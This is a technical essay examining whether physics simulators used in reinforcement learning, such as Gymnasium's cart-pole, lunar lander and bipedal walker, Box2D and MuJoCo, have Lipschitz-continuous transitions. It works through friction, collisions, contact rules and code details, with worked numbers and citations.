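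Step length affects L much more than the choice between these two methods does. The many-cart version in jeremybk21's file uses steps of 0.002 seconds instead of 0.02, which lowers the largest eigenvalue to 1.008. Over 500 steps the factor is only 52, but those steps cover one second instead of ten. With the original step length, one second gives a factor of 46. A one-step constant close to 1 may therefore mean only that the simulator takes short steps.

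A smooth simulator can also be inaccurate. Green simulated a pole falling from horizontal and swinging for 15 seconds with no push. With Euler's method and steps of 0.005 or 0.01 seconds, the pole rose higher on each swing, gaining energy despite some friction. Euler's method needed steps of about 0.0001 seconds to keep the final angle within 0.01 radians of the correct value. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the accelerations several times per step, needed steps of only a sixth of a second. Gymnasium uses Euler's method with steps about 200 times as long as the 0.0001 seconds Green needed. Balancing a pole for ten seconds is a different task from letting it swing, so the size of Green's error doesn't apply there. But a guarantee based on Gymnasium's Lipschitz constant covers only Gymnasium's cart-pole, and a guarantee for a real cart needs a separate argument.

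### Dry friction

Many cart-pole models, unlike Gymnasium's, include dry friction, a force of constant size that opposes the cart's motion. *Exercise 1*, a summer-school problem sheet by Diehl, Nurkanović and colleagues (2023), uses a friction force of 2 newtons, so the force jumps by 4 newtons when the velocity changes sign. If this friction were added to Gymnasium's cart-pole, two carts moving very slowly in opposite directions would differ after one step by 0.078 m/s in velocity and 0.117 rad/s in the pole's angular velocity, even under the same push. These differences are a fifth of the switching jump, but they come from the transition function itself, which therefore has no finite L on any region that includes zero velocity.

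The jump here comes from the time step, not the physics. For example, a real 1 kg block sliding at 0.01 m/s against 2 newtons of dry friction stops after 0.005 seconds, so two such blocks moving in opposite directions end up with the same velocity. Euler's method applies the initial friction for the full 0.02-second time step, which changes each block's velocity by 0.04 m/s. The block moving right ends up moving left at 0.03 m/s, and the block moving left ends up moving right at the same speed. The difference between their velocities grows from 0.02 to 0.06 m/s. Green describes the same fault in the cart simulation, where friction propels the cart instead of slowing it after the velocity changes sign partway through a step.

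A discontinuous force therefore doesn't have to produce discontinuous motion. A force changes velocity only gradually, so when the force changes suddenly, the graph of velocity against time has a corner but stays continuous. But if a cart hits a wall, its velocity changes abruptly.

To avoid the discontinuity, Green recommends friction proportional to velocity. Diehl and colleagues instead replace the sign function with tanh(v/σ), a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is steeper for smaller σ. Both make the transition function locally Lipschitz again, but a steep curve gives a large Lipschitz constant. With 2 newtons of friction in Gymnasium's cart-pole, σ = 1 m/s reduces a small gap in cart velocity by about 4% per step. With σ = 0.01, a small gap near zero velocity can grow 6.5-fold in one step.

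Too much smoothing can also hide real behaviour. In *Friction and the Inverted Pendulum Stabilization Problem*, Campbell, Crawford and Morris balanced a real pendulum on a motor-driven cart with a controller designed for friction proportional to velocity, but small oscillations persisted. They then modelled the friction more fully and smoothed its sign function over a velocity scale σ. Their analysis matched the experiment, in which the upright position was unstable, only when σ was below about 0.017 m/s. Using σ = 0.01 m/s, they designed a new controller that kept the pendulum upright without the oscillations.

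The full friction equations contain a second possible jump. In Imperial College London's *The Inverted Pendulum (or the Cart-Pole System)*, the pole's acceleration also depends on the sign of the force between track and cart, which changes if the swinging pole lifts the cart. With Gymnasium's masses, the pole would need an angular velocity of about 14.7 rad/s near upright to lift the cart. Since an ordinary episode stays below about 4 rad/s, a tester can ignore this jump.

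The outcome can be extremely sensitive to the starting state even when the friction force is continuous. Campbell and colleagues also tried a friction model that treats the touching surfaces as elastic bristles and makes the force vary continuously. With the original controller, a simulated pendulum that started 0.00034 radians from upright came to rest, while one that started at 0.00035 radians kept oscillating. If the oscillation moved the cart by one millimetre, the run constant for the cart's position would be at least 100 metres per radian.

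## How collisions and contact break the assumption

Gymnasium's cart-pole has no collisions, so with a fixed push its next state changes gradually as the current state changes. A collision changes velocity abruptly, so a small change in the current state can make the next state jump even when the action stays the same.

### A ball and a floor

Suppose a ball falls towards a floor at 5 m/s and each simulator step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the ball travels 10 centimetres per step. This example ignores gravity, which changes the ball's speed only slightly during a step. After hitting the floor, the ball rises at a fraction e of its impact speed, where e is the coefficient of restitution, here 0.6.

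One ball begins the step 10.1 centimetres above the floor and another begins it 9.9 centimetres above. The first ends the step 1 millimetre above the floor, still falling at 5 m/s. The second hits the floor just before the step ends and finishes 0.6 millimetres above it, rising at 3 m/s. Their final heights differ by only 0.4 millimetres, but their velocities differ by 8 m/s. As the starting heights approach 10 centimetres from opposite sides, the final heights converge but the velocities remain 8 m/s apart.

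For an impact speed u, the jump in velocity is (1 + e)u, where e is the coefficient of restitution. A ball that doesn't bounce (e = 0) still produces a jump of u, because its velocity drops to zero. The height after the step has only a corner, like the one in |x|, so on its own it would satisfy the assumption.

One step later, the first ball has bounced too. Both balls are rising at 3 m/s and their heights differ by 1.2 millimetres, down from 2 millimetres at the start. The jump therefore lasts a single step. A safety margin that depends only on height may never show it, but one that uses the velocity at a fixed step can jump by the full amount.

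*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators that compute derivatives as well as motion. It describes "saltation matrices", which carry a run's sensitivity across an impact, much as Donzé and Maler's formula does for a switch of equations. They work if impacts happen one at a time, at an angle to the surface, and in the same order in neighbouring runs.

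Contact can also erase differences between runs. Shu and colleagues give the example of a ball that comes to rest at the same place on a table whatever height it fell from. Its final position, as a function of starting height, therefore has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

### Grazing, corners and friction

The ball's jump lasts only briefly because both balls hit the floor at speed. Suppose instead that someone throws a ball upwards under a ceiling. A ball that would have risen a distance d past the ceiling hits it at a speed of √(2gd), where g is 9.8 m/s². Its later velocity differs by (1 + e)√(2gd) from that of a ball that just reaches the ceiling.

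With e = 0.6, the velocity difference is 0.22 m/s when d is a millimetre and 0.007 m/s when d is a micrometre. This difference shrinks to zero with d, so the outcome is continuous. But the ratio of the difference to d rises from 224 to about 7,100 and grows without bound as d shrinks, so the outcome is not Lipschitz, like the square root function near zero.

*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* describes grazing contact as a source of discontinuous transitions. It is one in some cases, such as when a small particle either just misses the edge of a table or hits it at full speed. A simulator can also turn the square-root change in the ceiling example into small jumps. If it checks for overlap only at the end of each step, it can miss a ball that would be past the ceiling for less than a step.

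The paper reports that discontinuities from contact were not a substantial limitation in practice. Its training method compares actions a finite distance apart, so the average slope is finite even across a jump. A tester can't rely on this, because the covering argument needs a bound that holds for every pair of starting states, including pairs on either side of a jump.

When two impacts happen at nearly the same time, a tiny change in the starting state can reverse their order and cause a large difference in velocity that remains after both impacts. Suppose two frictionless, perfectly bouncy walls meet at an angle of 100°, and a particle moves toward the corner along the line midway between them. If it is slightly to the left of the line, it hits the left wall first, then the right, and leaves at 20° to one side of the line. If it is slightly to the right, it leaves at 20° to the other side.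 At 5 m/s, two such particles are 3.4 metres apart one second after the impacts, however close together they started. A right-angled corner does not cause this difference, because particles go back in the direction they came from whichever wall they hit first.

Surfaces made of flat pieces have a similar problem. Shu and colleagues cite work from 2000 in which Popović and colleagues plotted the outcome of a particle bouncing off a polygonal obstacle. The outcome varied smoothly as long as the particle hit the same face, but jumped when it hit the next one. Popović and colleagues narrowed the gaps between outcomes by varying the surface normal used for each face.

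Friction between touching bodies often causes less trouble for the assumption. Under the usual Coulomb law, friction can't exceed a coefficient μ times the force pressing the surfaces together. A block on a slope stays put if μ is large enough and slides otherwise. As μ falls below the critical value, the block's acceleration rises continuously from zero, so the graph of acceleration against μ has a corner rather than a jump.

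A contact solver can also avoid the jump that Euler's method produced in the cart-pole with dry friction, by applying only enough friction to stop the sliding.

The transition becomes discontinuous again if the model uses a larger friction coefficient for bodies at rest than for sliding ones. On a 31° slope with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5, a block on the verge of slipping either stays still or accelerates at 0.85 m/s². After one second, its positions in the two cases differ by 42 centimetres.

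### What Box2D and MuJoCo do

Physics engines replace ideal collisions with rules that are faster and more stable to compute. Box2D is the two-dimensional engine behind Gymnasium's lunar lander and bipedal walker, and MuJoCo is a three-dimensional engine common in robotics research. The table covers Box2D 2.3 and MuJoCo with its default settings.

| Feature | What the engine does | Effect on the next state |
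|---|---|---|
| Box2D: repeated impulses | corrects velocities one contact at a time, over several rounds | keeps the jump at impact |
| Box2D: bounce threshold | ignores bounciness below an approach speed of 1 m/s | adds a jump |
| Box2D: overlap tolerance | leaves overlaps of up to 5 millimetres uncorrected | adds a corner, and helps to stop contacts flickering on and off |
| Box2D: stored impulses | starts each calculation from the previous step's answer | adds hidden variables |
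| Box2D: sleeping | freezes bodies that have barely moved for half a second | adds a small jump and a hidden timer |
| MuJoCo: soft contact | lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart over many steps | shrinks the jump, and adds a large finite constant |

An impulse is a push that changes velocity instantly. Box2D goes through the pairs of touching bodies one at a time, calculating and applying the impulse that stops the two bodies moving into each other. While the same bodies stay in contact, small changes in their velocities produce small changes in the impulses. But a body that doesn't reach the floor during the step receives no impulse, so a tiny change in the falling ball's starting height can still cause a jump in its velocity at the end of the step.

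When several contacts happen at once, this procedure produces a single outcome, even though ideal physics may not determine the order of impacts. If the rounds end before the velocities settle, the outcome can depend on the order in which Box2D lists the contacts.

The bounce threshold prevents endless tiny bounces. With e = 0.6, a ball that lands at 1.01 m/s leaves at 0.61 m/s, while one that lands at 0.99 m/s stays on the floor. This jump of about 0.6 m/s in outgoing speed doesn't exist in the ideal model. Sleeping causes a much smaller jump, because Box2D freezes a body only if it moves slower than 1 cm/s and turns slower than 2°/s.

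Two simulations with identical positions and velocities can have different next states because their stored impulses or sleep timers differ. The tester therefore has to count the impulses and the timer as part of the state, like the coordinates missing from the walker's observation.

Some other simulators avoid the jump, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. Shu and colleagues describe one such rule, under which two bodies must end each step either apart, with no impulse between them, or touching, with an impulse that pushes them apart. If a ball doesn't bounce, the impulse slows it just enough to reach the floor as the step ends. The ball that starts 10.1 centimetres up keeps falling at 5 m/s, and the one at 9.9 centimetres slows to 4.95 m/s. The velocity changes by at most 50 m/s per metre of starting height. This bound is one divided by the step length, so shorter steps make it larger.

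According to *Physical AI* (2026), MuJoCo treats the rule that bodies must not overlap as a soft constraint and solves an optimisation problem at each step. The paper describes the resulting dynamics as smooth, with slight overlap and some springiness as the trade-off.

MuJoCo's default settings don't make the next state fully continuous, however. The contact force includes damping, which acts strongly as soon as the bodies touch. For a frictionless ball landing at 5 m/s, MuJoCo's formula gives a jump in acceleration of about 480 m/s². Over the default step of 0.002 seconds, this produces a velocity jump of about 1 m/s, compared with at least 5 m/s for a rigid floor. The jump shrinks in proportion to the step length. Users can also set the initial strength of the contact close to zero, so that the force builds up gradually and the jump almost disappears.

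*TwinTrack* (2025) notes that gradients from simulators such as MJX, a version of MuJoCo that computes derivatives, are often discontinuous. That alone doesn't show that the state transitions are discontinuous, because a continuous function with a corner, such as |x|, also has a discontinuous gradient.

Once the bodies are touching, soft contact can still have a large one-step Lipschitz constant. In *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization*, a robot leg simulated in MuJoCo drops to the ground and then oscillates at about 100 hertz, with 4,000 control steps per second. For a body bouncing on a simple spring of that frequency, one extra millimetre of compression changes the velocity by about 0.1 m/s in a single step, which is a factor of 99 when position is measured in metres and velocity in metres per second. The body stays on the spring for half an oscillation, or 20 steps, and multiplying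 the factors over those steps gives a bound of about 10⁴⁰ on how much a difference between two states can grow. Without damping, two such bodies that arrive at the same speed, 1 millimetre apart, also leave 1 millimetre apart.

Much of this factor comes from the units. If the tester divides velocities by 628, the spring's frequency in radians per second, the factor falls to 1.01 per step and 1.3 over the whole bounce. The same scaling raises the factor for free flight to 1.08 per step.

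### Cart-pole with walls

Schnell and Thuerey (2024), in *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics*, added walls at −w and w to a cart-pole with the same masses and pole length as Gymnasium's. If a step takes the cart a distance d past the right-hand wall, the code moves it from w + d to w − d and reverses its velocity. The position is continuous under this rule but, as they point out, the velocity is not.

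Suppose the wall is at 1 metre, steps last 0.04 seconds, and two carts are moving right at 1.5 m/s. One ends the step at 0.9999 metres and the other at 1.0001. The code leaves the first cart unchanged, but moves the second to 0.9999 and reverses its velocity. The carts are now in the same place, with velocities of 1.5 and −1.5 m/s.

With no push, the first cart hits the wall in the next step and the carts are again only 0.2 millimetres apart. With a push of 10 newtons to the right and the poles upright, the carts' velocities differ by 0.78 m/s after that step, however close together the carts were. The code adds the effect of the push before it reverses the velocity, so the first cart speeds up to 1.89 m/s and then leaves the wall at −1.89 m/s. The second cart is already moving left, and the same push slows it to −1.11 m/s.

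In continuous time, the first cart would have hit the wall at the start of the step, and the push would have slowed it afterwards too. The lasting part of the jump is therefore an artefact of the simulation, and halving the step length halves it.

The policy itself can create a lasting gap between the two systems' states, because it observes opposite cart velocities for one step. If it pushes each cart against its direction of travel with 10 newtons, the carts end the next step at almost the same velocity, but the opposite pushes leave the poles' angular velocities 1.17 rad/s apart.

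As Schnell and Thuerey describe it, the wall rule also omits an impact's effect on the pole, changing only the cart's position and velocity. On a real cart, reversing from 1.5 to −1.5 m/s would jerk the hinge and start an upright pole rotating at about 4.5 rad/s.

In one set of experiments, a cart carrying four poles hit a wall about four times per episode with the narrowest wall spacing and about once with the widest. Three of the four training methods still solved the task, although all of them use gradients. Gradient-based training can succeed by using the slopes on either side of the jump that a collision causes, but a tester has to bound the change across that jump.

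### Are physics simulators smooth?

Papers disagree about whether following physical laws is enough to make a simulator's transitions smooth. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) say that it often is, and give MuJoCo and a pendulum as examples. This is true of the pendulum, which touches nothing. MuJoCo's soft contact makes its transitions closer to smooth than those of a rigid-body engine, but with the default settings they can still jump when objects first touch.

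Their formal definition measures the distance between next states much as total variation does, so Asadi and colleagues' objection to total variation also applies to it. Even the pendulum, which satisfies the ordinary Lipschitz condition, fails this definition.

Schnell and Thuerey argue that most simulators have well-behaved gradients because laws such as energy conservation limit how much a state can change. These laws limit the size of a state, but not the gap between two states. In their cart-pole with walls, the impact preserves the cart's speed and so its kinetic energy, but two carts with the same energy can still end up with opposite velocities.

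Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that Box2D environments are only partly smooth. They argue that the exceptions, such as states in which the lunar lander lands or crashes, make up a vanishing fraction of the possible states. This supports their use of smoothness to guide training. For a tester, the fraction of runs that pass through these exceptions matters more, and every successful landing includes a touchdown.

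A wrong smoothness assumption can also cause errors far from contact. *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics* (2026) uses a one-dimensional task in which an agent must reach an object, pick it up and carry it to a target. A smoothness penalty on the whole state distorted the estimated cost over broad regions where the agent wasn't yet holding the object. The paper attributes these errors to the agent's inability to move the object from a distance, so the jump at contact isn't their only cause.

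Ke, Zhang and colleagues (*CCIL*, 2023) expect physical systems to have some local continuity, but say that most robotics problems combine it with discontinuities such as making and breaking contact. Their method learns a model of the transitions from demonstrations and uses it to generate extra training examples. The method enforces as much continuity as the data permit and discards regions that appear discontinuous.

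*Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that physical systems are typically continuous over small ranges of motion. That is reasonable for most small ranges, but not for one that includes a point of impact.

*Physics-informed Value Learner for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tasks with a lot of contact as having "hybrid, non-Lipschitz dynamics" and notes that simulators often record contact as a category, such as touching or not touching. If the state includes such a flag, the flag changes from 0 to 1 at contact, even if the forces build up gradually.

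Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) give the most detailed account in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*. Their method estimates how far each state is from a goal and limits how steeply that estimate can change. They assume that the transitions and the optimal value function are both Lipschitz, and they check these assumptions for each test environment in an appendix.

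| Environment | Task | Lipschitz transitions | Lipschitz optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmaze | move a point through a maze | yes | yes |
| Antmaze | walk a four-legged robot through a maze | not strictly | plausible |
| Humanoidmaze | walk a humanoid through a maze | not strictly | plausible |
| Antsoccer | dribble a ball with a four-legged robot | no | generally not |
| Cube | pick up and arrange blocks | no | no |
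| Scene | move objects and press lock buttons | no | no |

In the two maze-walking rows, a jump in the transitions need not cause a jump in the outcome. Each footfall may change a leg's velocity abruptly without much effect on how long the robot takes to reach its goal. This is plausible for the best possible behaviour, which the last column describes. A particular learned policy may stumble if a footfall differs slightly, so the column is of little use for estimating the run constant that a tester needs.

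The results don't show how much the violations reduce performance. On one dataset for the largest maze, the basic version of the method succeeded in 82% of attempts with the point and 8% with the four-legged robot. But the drop may be partly due to the size of the robot's state, which has 29 numbers compared with the point's two. A similar method without the steepness constraint also fell, from 69% to zero. In a hierarchical version, Giammarino and Qureshi applied the constraint only to the robot's coordinates and reached 59%. This is consistent with the robot's position changing more regularly than its leg velocities, although the hierarchy may account for some of the gain.

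Both assumptions fail on the cube and scene tasks. On cube, the hierarchical version succeeded in 12% of attempts and the best rival in 32%. On scene, it scored 55% and the best rival 52%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

The "yes" for pointmaze covers only the obstacle-free part of the maze, for which Giammarino and Qureshi state the assumption, but the point often touches the walls. With one of the methods they compared, it was in collision for 46% to 85% of time steps, depending on the maze and the data. The state contains only the point's position, so a wall that stops the point usually just adds a kink to the transition function, which stays Lipschitz continuous. At the end of a wall, however, one point can stop while its neighbour moves past, which can break the assumption.

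## Lunar lander and bipedal walker: reading the code for breaks

The source files for lunar lander and bipedal walker define bodies, hinges and ground, and apply forces. Box2D computes the motion, so unlike cart-pole's file, they don't contain the equations of motion. A tester can still read them line by line to check whether each element can turn a tiny difference between two states into a large one.

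The lander's constants below come from version 2 of the lander, in the *lunar_lander.py* file that Oleg Klimov wrote for OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. Gymnasium's listed changes for version 3 affect the wind, the clean-up between episodes and the stated observation ranges, but not the engines, the ground or the contact rules. The walker's constants come from gmgn, a Rust library that mirrors Gymnasium's walker. CARL, a library for varying the physics of such simulators, lists the same frame rate, scale, gravity and friction. Both simulators run at 50 steps per second with a gravity of 10 m/s², counting one Box2D unit as a metre.

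### The lander's code

| Element | What it does | Effect on the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting push | applies one random force for one step | smooth |
| Gravity and thrust | change the velocity, depending on the craft's angle | smooth |
| Engine thresholds | switch engines on at set action values | jump in the action, none in the state |
| Engine noise | varies each burst's strength and direction | random, but smooth once the draws are fixed |
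| Ground | joins random heights with straight lines | random between episodes, fixed within one |
| Leg hinges | motors press the legs against stops | corners, and a jump when a leg hits a stop |
| Leg contact | stops the foot | jump |
| Leg flags | change between 0 and 1 | jump |
| Optional wind | blows only while neither flag is 1 | smooth in flight, jump at touchdown |
| Crash and off-screen rules | end the episode with −100 points | jump in the reward, none in the state |
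| Rest rule | ends the episode with +100 points | jump in the reward, small jump in the state |

Lin and colleagues vary the starting push in their tests. The push acts for a single step, so it sets the initial velocity. A force of 1,000, the default maximum in each direction, gives about 4 m/s. Lin and colleagues use a limit of 1,500, the value suggested in a code comment for a harder game. That force gives about 6 m/s.

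### The lander in flight

The shapes and densities in the file give the craft a mass of 4.96 kg, of which the two legs make up only 0.14 kg. An average full burst of the main engine changes the velocity by 0.35 m/s per step in the direction the craft points. Gravity takes away 0.2 m/s. If θ is the craft's angle, measured anticlockwise from upright, one step with the main engine on is

vₓ → vₓ − 0.35·sin θ,

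v_y → v_y + 0.35·cos θ − 0.2.

Box2D then moves the craft by 0.02 times the new velocity and turns it by 0.02 times its angular velocity. A burst from a side engine changes the angular velocity by about 0.1 rad/s and the velocity by about 0.05 m/s.

These equations contain only sums, sines and cosines. Unlike cart-pole's equations, they have no squared velocity, so the one-step Lipschitz constant L holds at any speed. The legs add a squared term, but it is too small to matter here. Under the same action, the velocity changes of two landers differ only if their angles differ, by at most 0.35 m/s per radian of difference. With metres, radians and seconds as units, L in the Euclidean norm is about 1.19 while the main engine fires and 1.01 while it is off.

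Gymnasium lists a known bug in the lunar lander: the side engines' position on the craft depends on the craft's orientation. This happens because the code uses 17 pixels for the horizontal offset and 14 for the vertical one. A side engine therefore turns the craft about a quarter more strongly when the craft is on its side than when it is upright. The physics is wrong, but the effect changes gradually with the angle, so the bug doesn't break the Lipschitz assumption.

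Raising L to a power again greatly overstates how fast two runs separate. In flight, a difference in angular velocity leads to a difference in angle, then in velocity, then in position. Apart from the small effect of the side-engine bug, none of these later differences feeds back into angular velocity, so gaps grow as a power of time rather than exponentially. If two upright landers differ only slightly in angular velocity and both fire the main engine for 100 steps, the gap between their states grows about 42-fold, whereas 1.19¹⁰⁰ is about 36 million.

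### Published bounds for a simpler lander

Strong, Surya and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control*, derive bounds of this kind for a lander with six state variables. Let u₁ be the throttle of the main engine and u₂ and u₃ those of the side engines, each from 0 to 1. With their parameter values, the accelerations are

dvₓ/dt = −9u₁·sin θ + 3(u₃ − u₂)·cos θ,

dv_y/dt = 9u₁·cos θ + 3(u₃ − u₂)·sin θ − 1.62,

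dω/dt = 3(u₃ − u₂).

They first bound the change in each linear acceleration per radian by adding up the maximum thrusts, which gives 9 + 3 + 3 = 15. They then use more careful trigonometry to lower the bound to 12, because the side engines oppose each other. Gravity doesn't appear in the bound because it acts equally on both landers.

These bounds form a sensitivity matrix, with one entry for each pair of variables. Strong and colleagues also show how to turn the matrix into a single Lipschitz constant for the rate of change. Here that constant is 12√2, or about 17, which is valid but loose because it allows both accelerations to change at their maximum rate at the same angle. Turning the craft only rotates the thrust, whose total size is at most √(9² + 3²), so the exact constant is about 9.5.

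For a tester, the matrix is more useful than the single constant. If two landers are a metre apart but otherwise identical, the constant of 17 allows their rates of change to differ by up to 17. The matrix has zeros in the position columns, so the rates must be equal.

Strong and colleagues use the matrix to bound how an unknown system could behave between recorded data points, and they train a controller against the worst case. With 30,000 data points, the controller's average cost was 1.71, compared with 1.54 when they trained it on the true equations. The cost fell from 1.71 to 1.62 when they also specified that positions and angle change at the rates given by the velocities. The bounds are therefore tight enough for practical use in flight.

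Unlike Gymnasium's lander, this model has no legs, ground contact or noise, and its engines throttle smoothly down to zero. Its main engine can accelerate the craft at 9 m/s² against a gravity of 1.62 m/s², while the average figures in Gymnasium are 17.5 and 10. Putting Gymnasium's average thrusts into the same formula gives about 20 instead of 12. Strong and colleagues' numbers therefore don't apply to Gymnasium's lander, but the derivation does while the craft is in the air.

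### Engine thresholds

In the default version of the lander, the next velocities differ by about 0.35 m/s at a boundary between firing the main engine and doing nothing. At a boundary between firing the left and right side engines, the next angular velocities differ by about 0.2 rad/s, a third of the jump in cart-pole.

The continuous version has these jumps too. Each action is two numbers from −1 to 1. If the first number, a, is above zero, the main engine runs at a power of (1 + a)/2, so it starts at half power. The engine changes the velocity by about 0.175 m/s when a is 0.001 and has no effect when a is −0.001. The side engines stay off while the second number is between −0.5 and 0.5. Just outside that range, one of them starts at half power, which changes the angular velocity by about 0.05 rad/s.

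According to Gymnasium's documentation, an action of exactly zero gives half power, but in *lunar_lander.py* the engine fires only above zero. The reset command depends on the engine staying off at zero, because it takes one step with that action to produce the first observation.

The thresholds divide the possible actions into six regions, with the main engine on or off and the side engines firing left, right or not at all. The next state is a Lipschitz function of the action within each region but jumps at the boundaries, so there is no action constant M and no closed-loop constant L + P·M, even for a policy whose output is continuous. Continuous actions therefore don't solve this problem in lunar lander, although a continuous push does in cart-pole.

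The documentation justifies on-off control with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem about optimal control. Under this principle, the best landing uses the main engine at full power or not at all, so a well-trained policy may well switch abruptly between the two.

### Noise and ground

At every step, the code draws two random numbers that disturb whichever engine is firing. One varies the main engine's strength between 50% and 150% of its average. The other pushes the craft sideways by up to 0.09 m/s. The weakest full burst adds 0.17 m/s, which is less than gravity takes away. The strongest burst raises L from 1.19 to about 1.30. After 100 bursts, the noise in engine strength alone gives the craft's velocity a standard deviation of about 1 m/s.

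The engines also emit particles, but these collide only with the ground, not the craft. The plangym library has its own version of the lander, which omits the particles to run faster.

The ground consists of ten straight segments, each two metres wide. The code draws seven heights at random, fixes five others around the landing pad, and averages neighbouring heights to smooth the ground. The pad is always flat, and no slope elsewhere is steeper than about 48°. The ground does not change during an episode, and its height is a Lipschitz function of horizontal position, with corners where segments meet.

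### Touchdown, crash and rest

When one of the light feet reaches the ground, its velocity jumps, as in any Box2D impact. The body's velocity jumps less because the legs work as shock absorbers. Each leg hangs from a hinge whose motor resists folding with a torque of up to 40 newton metres, so one leg can slow the body by only about 0.2 m/s per step.

The episode ends in a crash if the craft's body touches the ground, however gently. In a level landing, the underside of the body is about 23 centimetres above the ground when the feet touch. A rough calculation with the engines off suggests that above about 2 m/s, the legs fold so far that the body hits the ground. The outcome changes abruptly from a safe landing to a crash at this speed, but the smallest distance between body and ground during the landing varies continuously with landing speed, so it would make a better safety margin than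 the 100-point penalty.

When a leg's flag changes to 1, the reward rises by 10 points. The flag can be 0 while the leg is still on the ground, because the code resets it whenever the leg leaves any ground segment. A foot sliding from one segment to the next usually touches the new one before leaving the old one, so the flag ends at 0. Two segments meet in the middle of the landing pad, so this can happen there. The flag therefore depends on the order of past contacts as well as the craft's position, and with wind enabled it also affects the motion. At the default setting, a gust that stops at touchdown can change the craft's velocity by up to 0.06 m/s per step.

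A landing counts as safe when Box2D puts the craft to sleep, which happens after half a second (25 steps) of almost no movement. The policy has to mostly keep the engines off during that time, because a typical burst moves the craft too fast for it to sleep. If the policy fires a late burst in only one of two neighbouring runs, that run can finish up to 25 steps after the other.

The code awards the 100 points for coming to rest anywhere on the ground, whereas Lin and colleagues also require the craft to be on the pad. The pad extends two metres to either side of the centre, so the distance from the resting place to the pad's edge is a natural margin. But a small change in the craft's state can change the resting place abruptly. With a friction coefficient of about 0.14 between legs and ground, the craft slides down any slope steeper than about 8°. If the ground falls away beyond the edge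 of the pad, one craft can come to rest on the pad while another, from a nearly identical state, tips over the edge and slides away.

### The walker's code

| Element | What it does | Effect on the next state or observation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting push | changes the hull's speed by up to about 1.5 cm/s | smooth |
| Hinged body in the air | swings under gravity and motor torques | smooth, with a constant that grows with speed |
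| Motors | drive each joint, with a torque limit set by the action | finite but large constant |
| Joint stops | limit the hips and knees | jump in Box2D 2.3, finite but large constant in 2.4 |
| Leg contact | stops the part that touches the ground | jump |
| Contact flags | change between 0 and 1, for the lower legs only | jump |
| Rangefinder | measures distances along ten rays | jump at obstacle edges |
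| Ground | joins 200 random heights, plus obstacles in the hardcore version | random between episodes, fixed within one |
| Fall rule | ends the episode with −100 points | jump in the reward, none in the state |
| Finish line | ends the episode after 84 metres | jump in episode length, none in the state |

### A jointed body in the air

The walker has a hull, two upper legs and two lower legs, joined at the hips and knees. While it is in the air, its motion follows an equation of the form

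(mass matrix) × (accelerations) = (torques and gravity) − (terms with squared speeds).

The mass matrix describes how strongly the body resists each combination of movements, and its entries are smooth functions of the joint angles. To find the accelerations, the simulator in effect divides by this matrix. A jump could arise only if the matrix became singular, which is the equivalent of a zero denominator. The body would then be able to move in some way without kinetic energy, which is impossible because every part has mass. The denominator in cart-pole's equations stays above zero for the same reason.

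Because the speeds are squared, the constant is again finite only if the joint speeds have a limit. Collisions between the legs, or between a leg and the hull, can't add discontinuities, because the code lets each part of the walker collide only with the ground.

Box2D approximates this equation with repeated corrections, up to 180 rounds for velocities and 60 for positions in both simulators. It stops correcting positions early once the joints line up to within 5 millimetres. Two nearly identical walkers can therefore receive different numbers of corrections, which can cause a discontinuity of at most a few millimetres even when they are in the air. The lander's hinges have the same problem.

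### Why the motors don't jump

Gymnasium describes the walker's actions as motor speeds, but according to the page *BipedalWalker v2*, torque control is the default and speed control requires changing the code. Under torque control, the sign of the action sets a target speed of ±4 rad/s for a hip and ±6 rad/s for a knee. The size of the action sets the maximum torque, up to 80 newton metres.

The turning impulse from a hip motor is a Lipschitz function of the action a with constant 1.6, even at zero, where the sign function changes the motor's target from 4 to −4 rad/s. The next state would jump there if the motor always had its full torque, but the torque limit is proportional to |a|. In a step of 0.02 seconds, the motor can apply an impulse of at most 80 × |a| × 0.02, or 1.6|a|. For actions of 0.001 and −0.001, the impulses are at most 0.0016 in either direction, so they differ by at most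 0.0032. In general, two actions a and b with opposite signs give impulses that differ by at most 1.6(|a| + |b|), which equals 1.6|a − b|. The same bound holds for two actions with the same sign.

The Lipschitz constant for the motion is large because the legs are light. With the thigh held still, an impulse of 1.6 would change the speed of a lower leg by about 15 rad/s, so a difference of 0.1 in the action can change the knee's speed by 1.5 rad/s in one step. Once the joint reaches its target speed, extra torque has no effect, so the transition function has a corner there but no jump.

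gmgn provides an accidental check. Rust's sign function returns 1 at zero, while the one in Python's NumPy library returns 0. For the motors this makes no difference, because the torque limit is zero there. But the code that generates the ground also uses the sign function, to nudge the height back towards its average, and here no limit shrinks to zero. The ground therefore starts out flat in Gymnasium, while in gmgn it has ripples about a centimetre high.

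### Joint stops, feet and falls

The walker's hips can turn from −0.8 to 1.1 radians and its knees from −1.6 to −0.1. Hitting one of these limits is like a collision inside the body. Box2D 2.3 enforces a limit only if the joint has already reached it when the step begins. Suppose two knees are moving towards the limit at 6 rad/s, one exactly at the limit and the other just short of it. The first stops at once, while the second keeps its speed for one more step and overshoots by 0.12 radians, or 7°. Box2D pushes it back in the following step but leaves errors of up to 2° uncorrected, so the knees' angles still differ by about 2° however close they were at first.

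gmgn uses a Rust port of Box2D 2.4, which slows a joint just enough that it reaches its stop at the end of the time step. This gives a large but finite Lipschitz constant of 50 rad/s per radian of angle. Shu and colleagues describe a similar rule for contacts, which also gives a large but finite constant. Whether the walker satisfies the Lipschitz assumption at its joint stops can therefore depend on the version of Box2D.

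Every footfall also causes a jump in the foot's velocity. The upper legs can hit the ground too, for example when the walker stumbles over a stump, but the code sets contact flags only for the lower legs, so the velocities can jump without any flag changing. The flags have the same fault as the lander's, and it matters more here because the ground segments are only 47 centimetres wide, so the feet cross many joins in a run.

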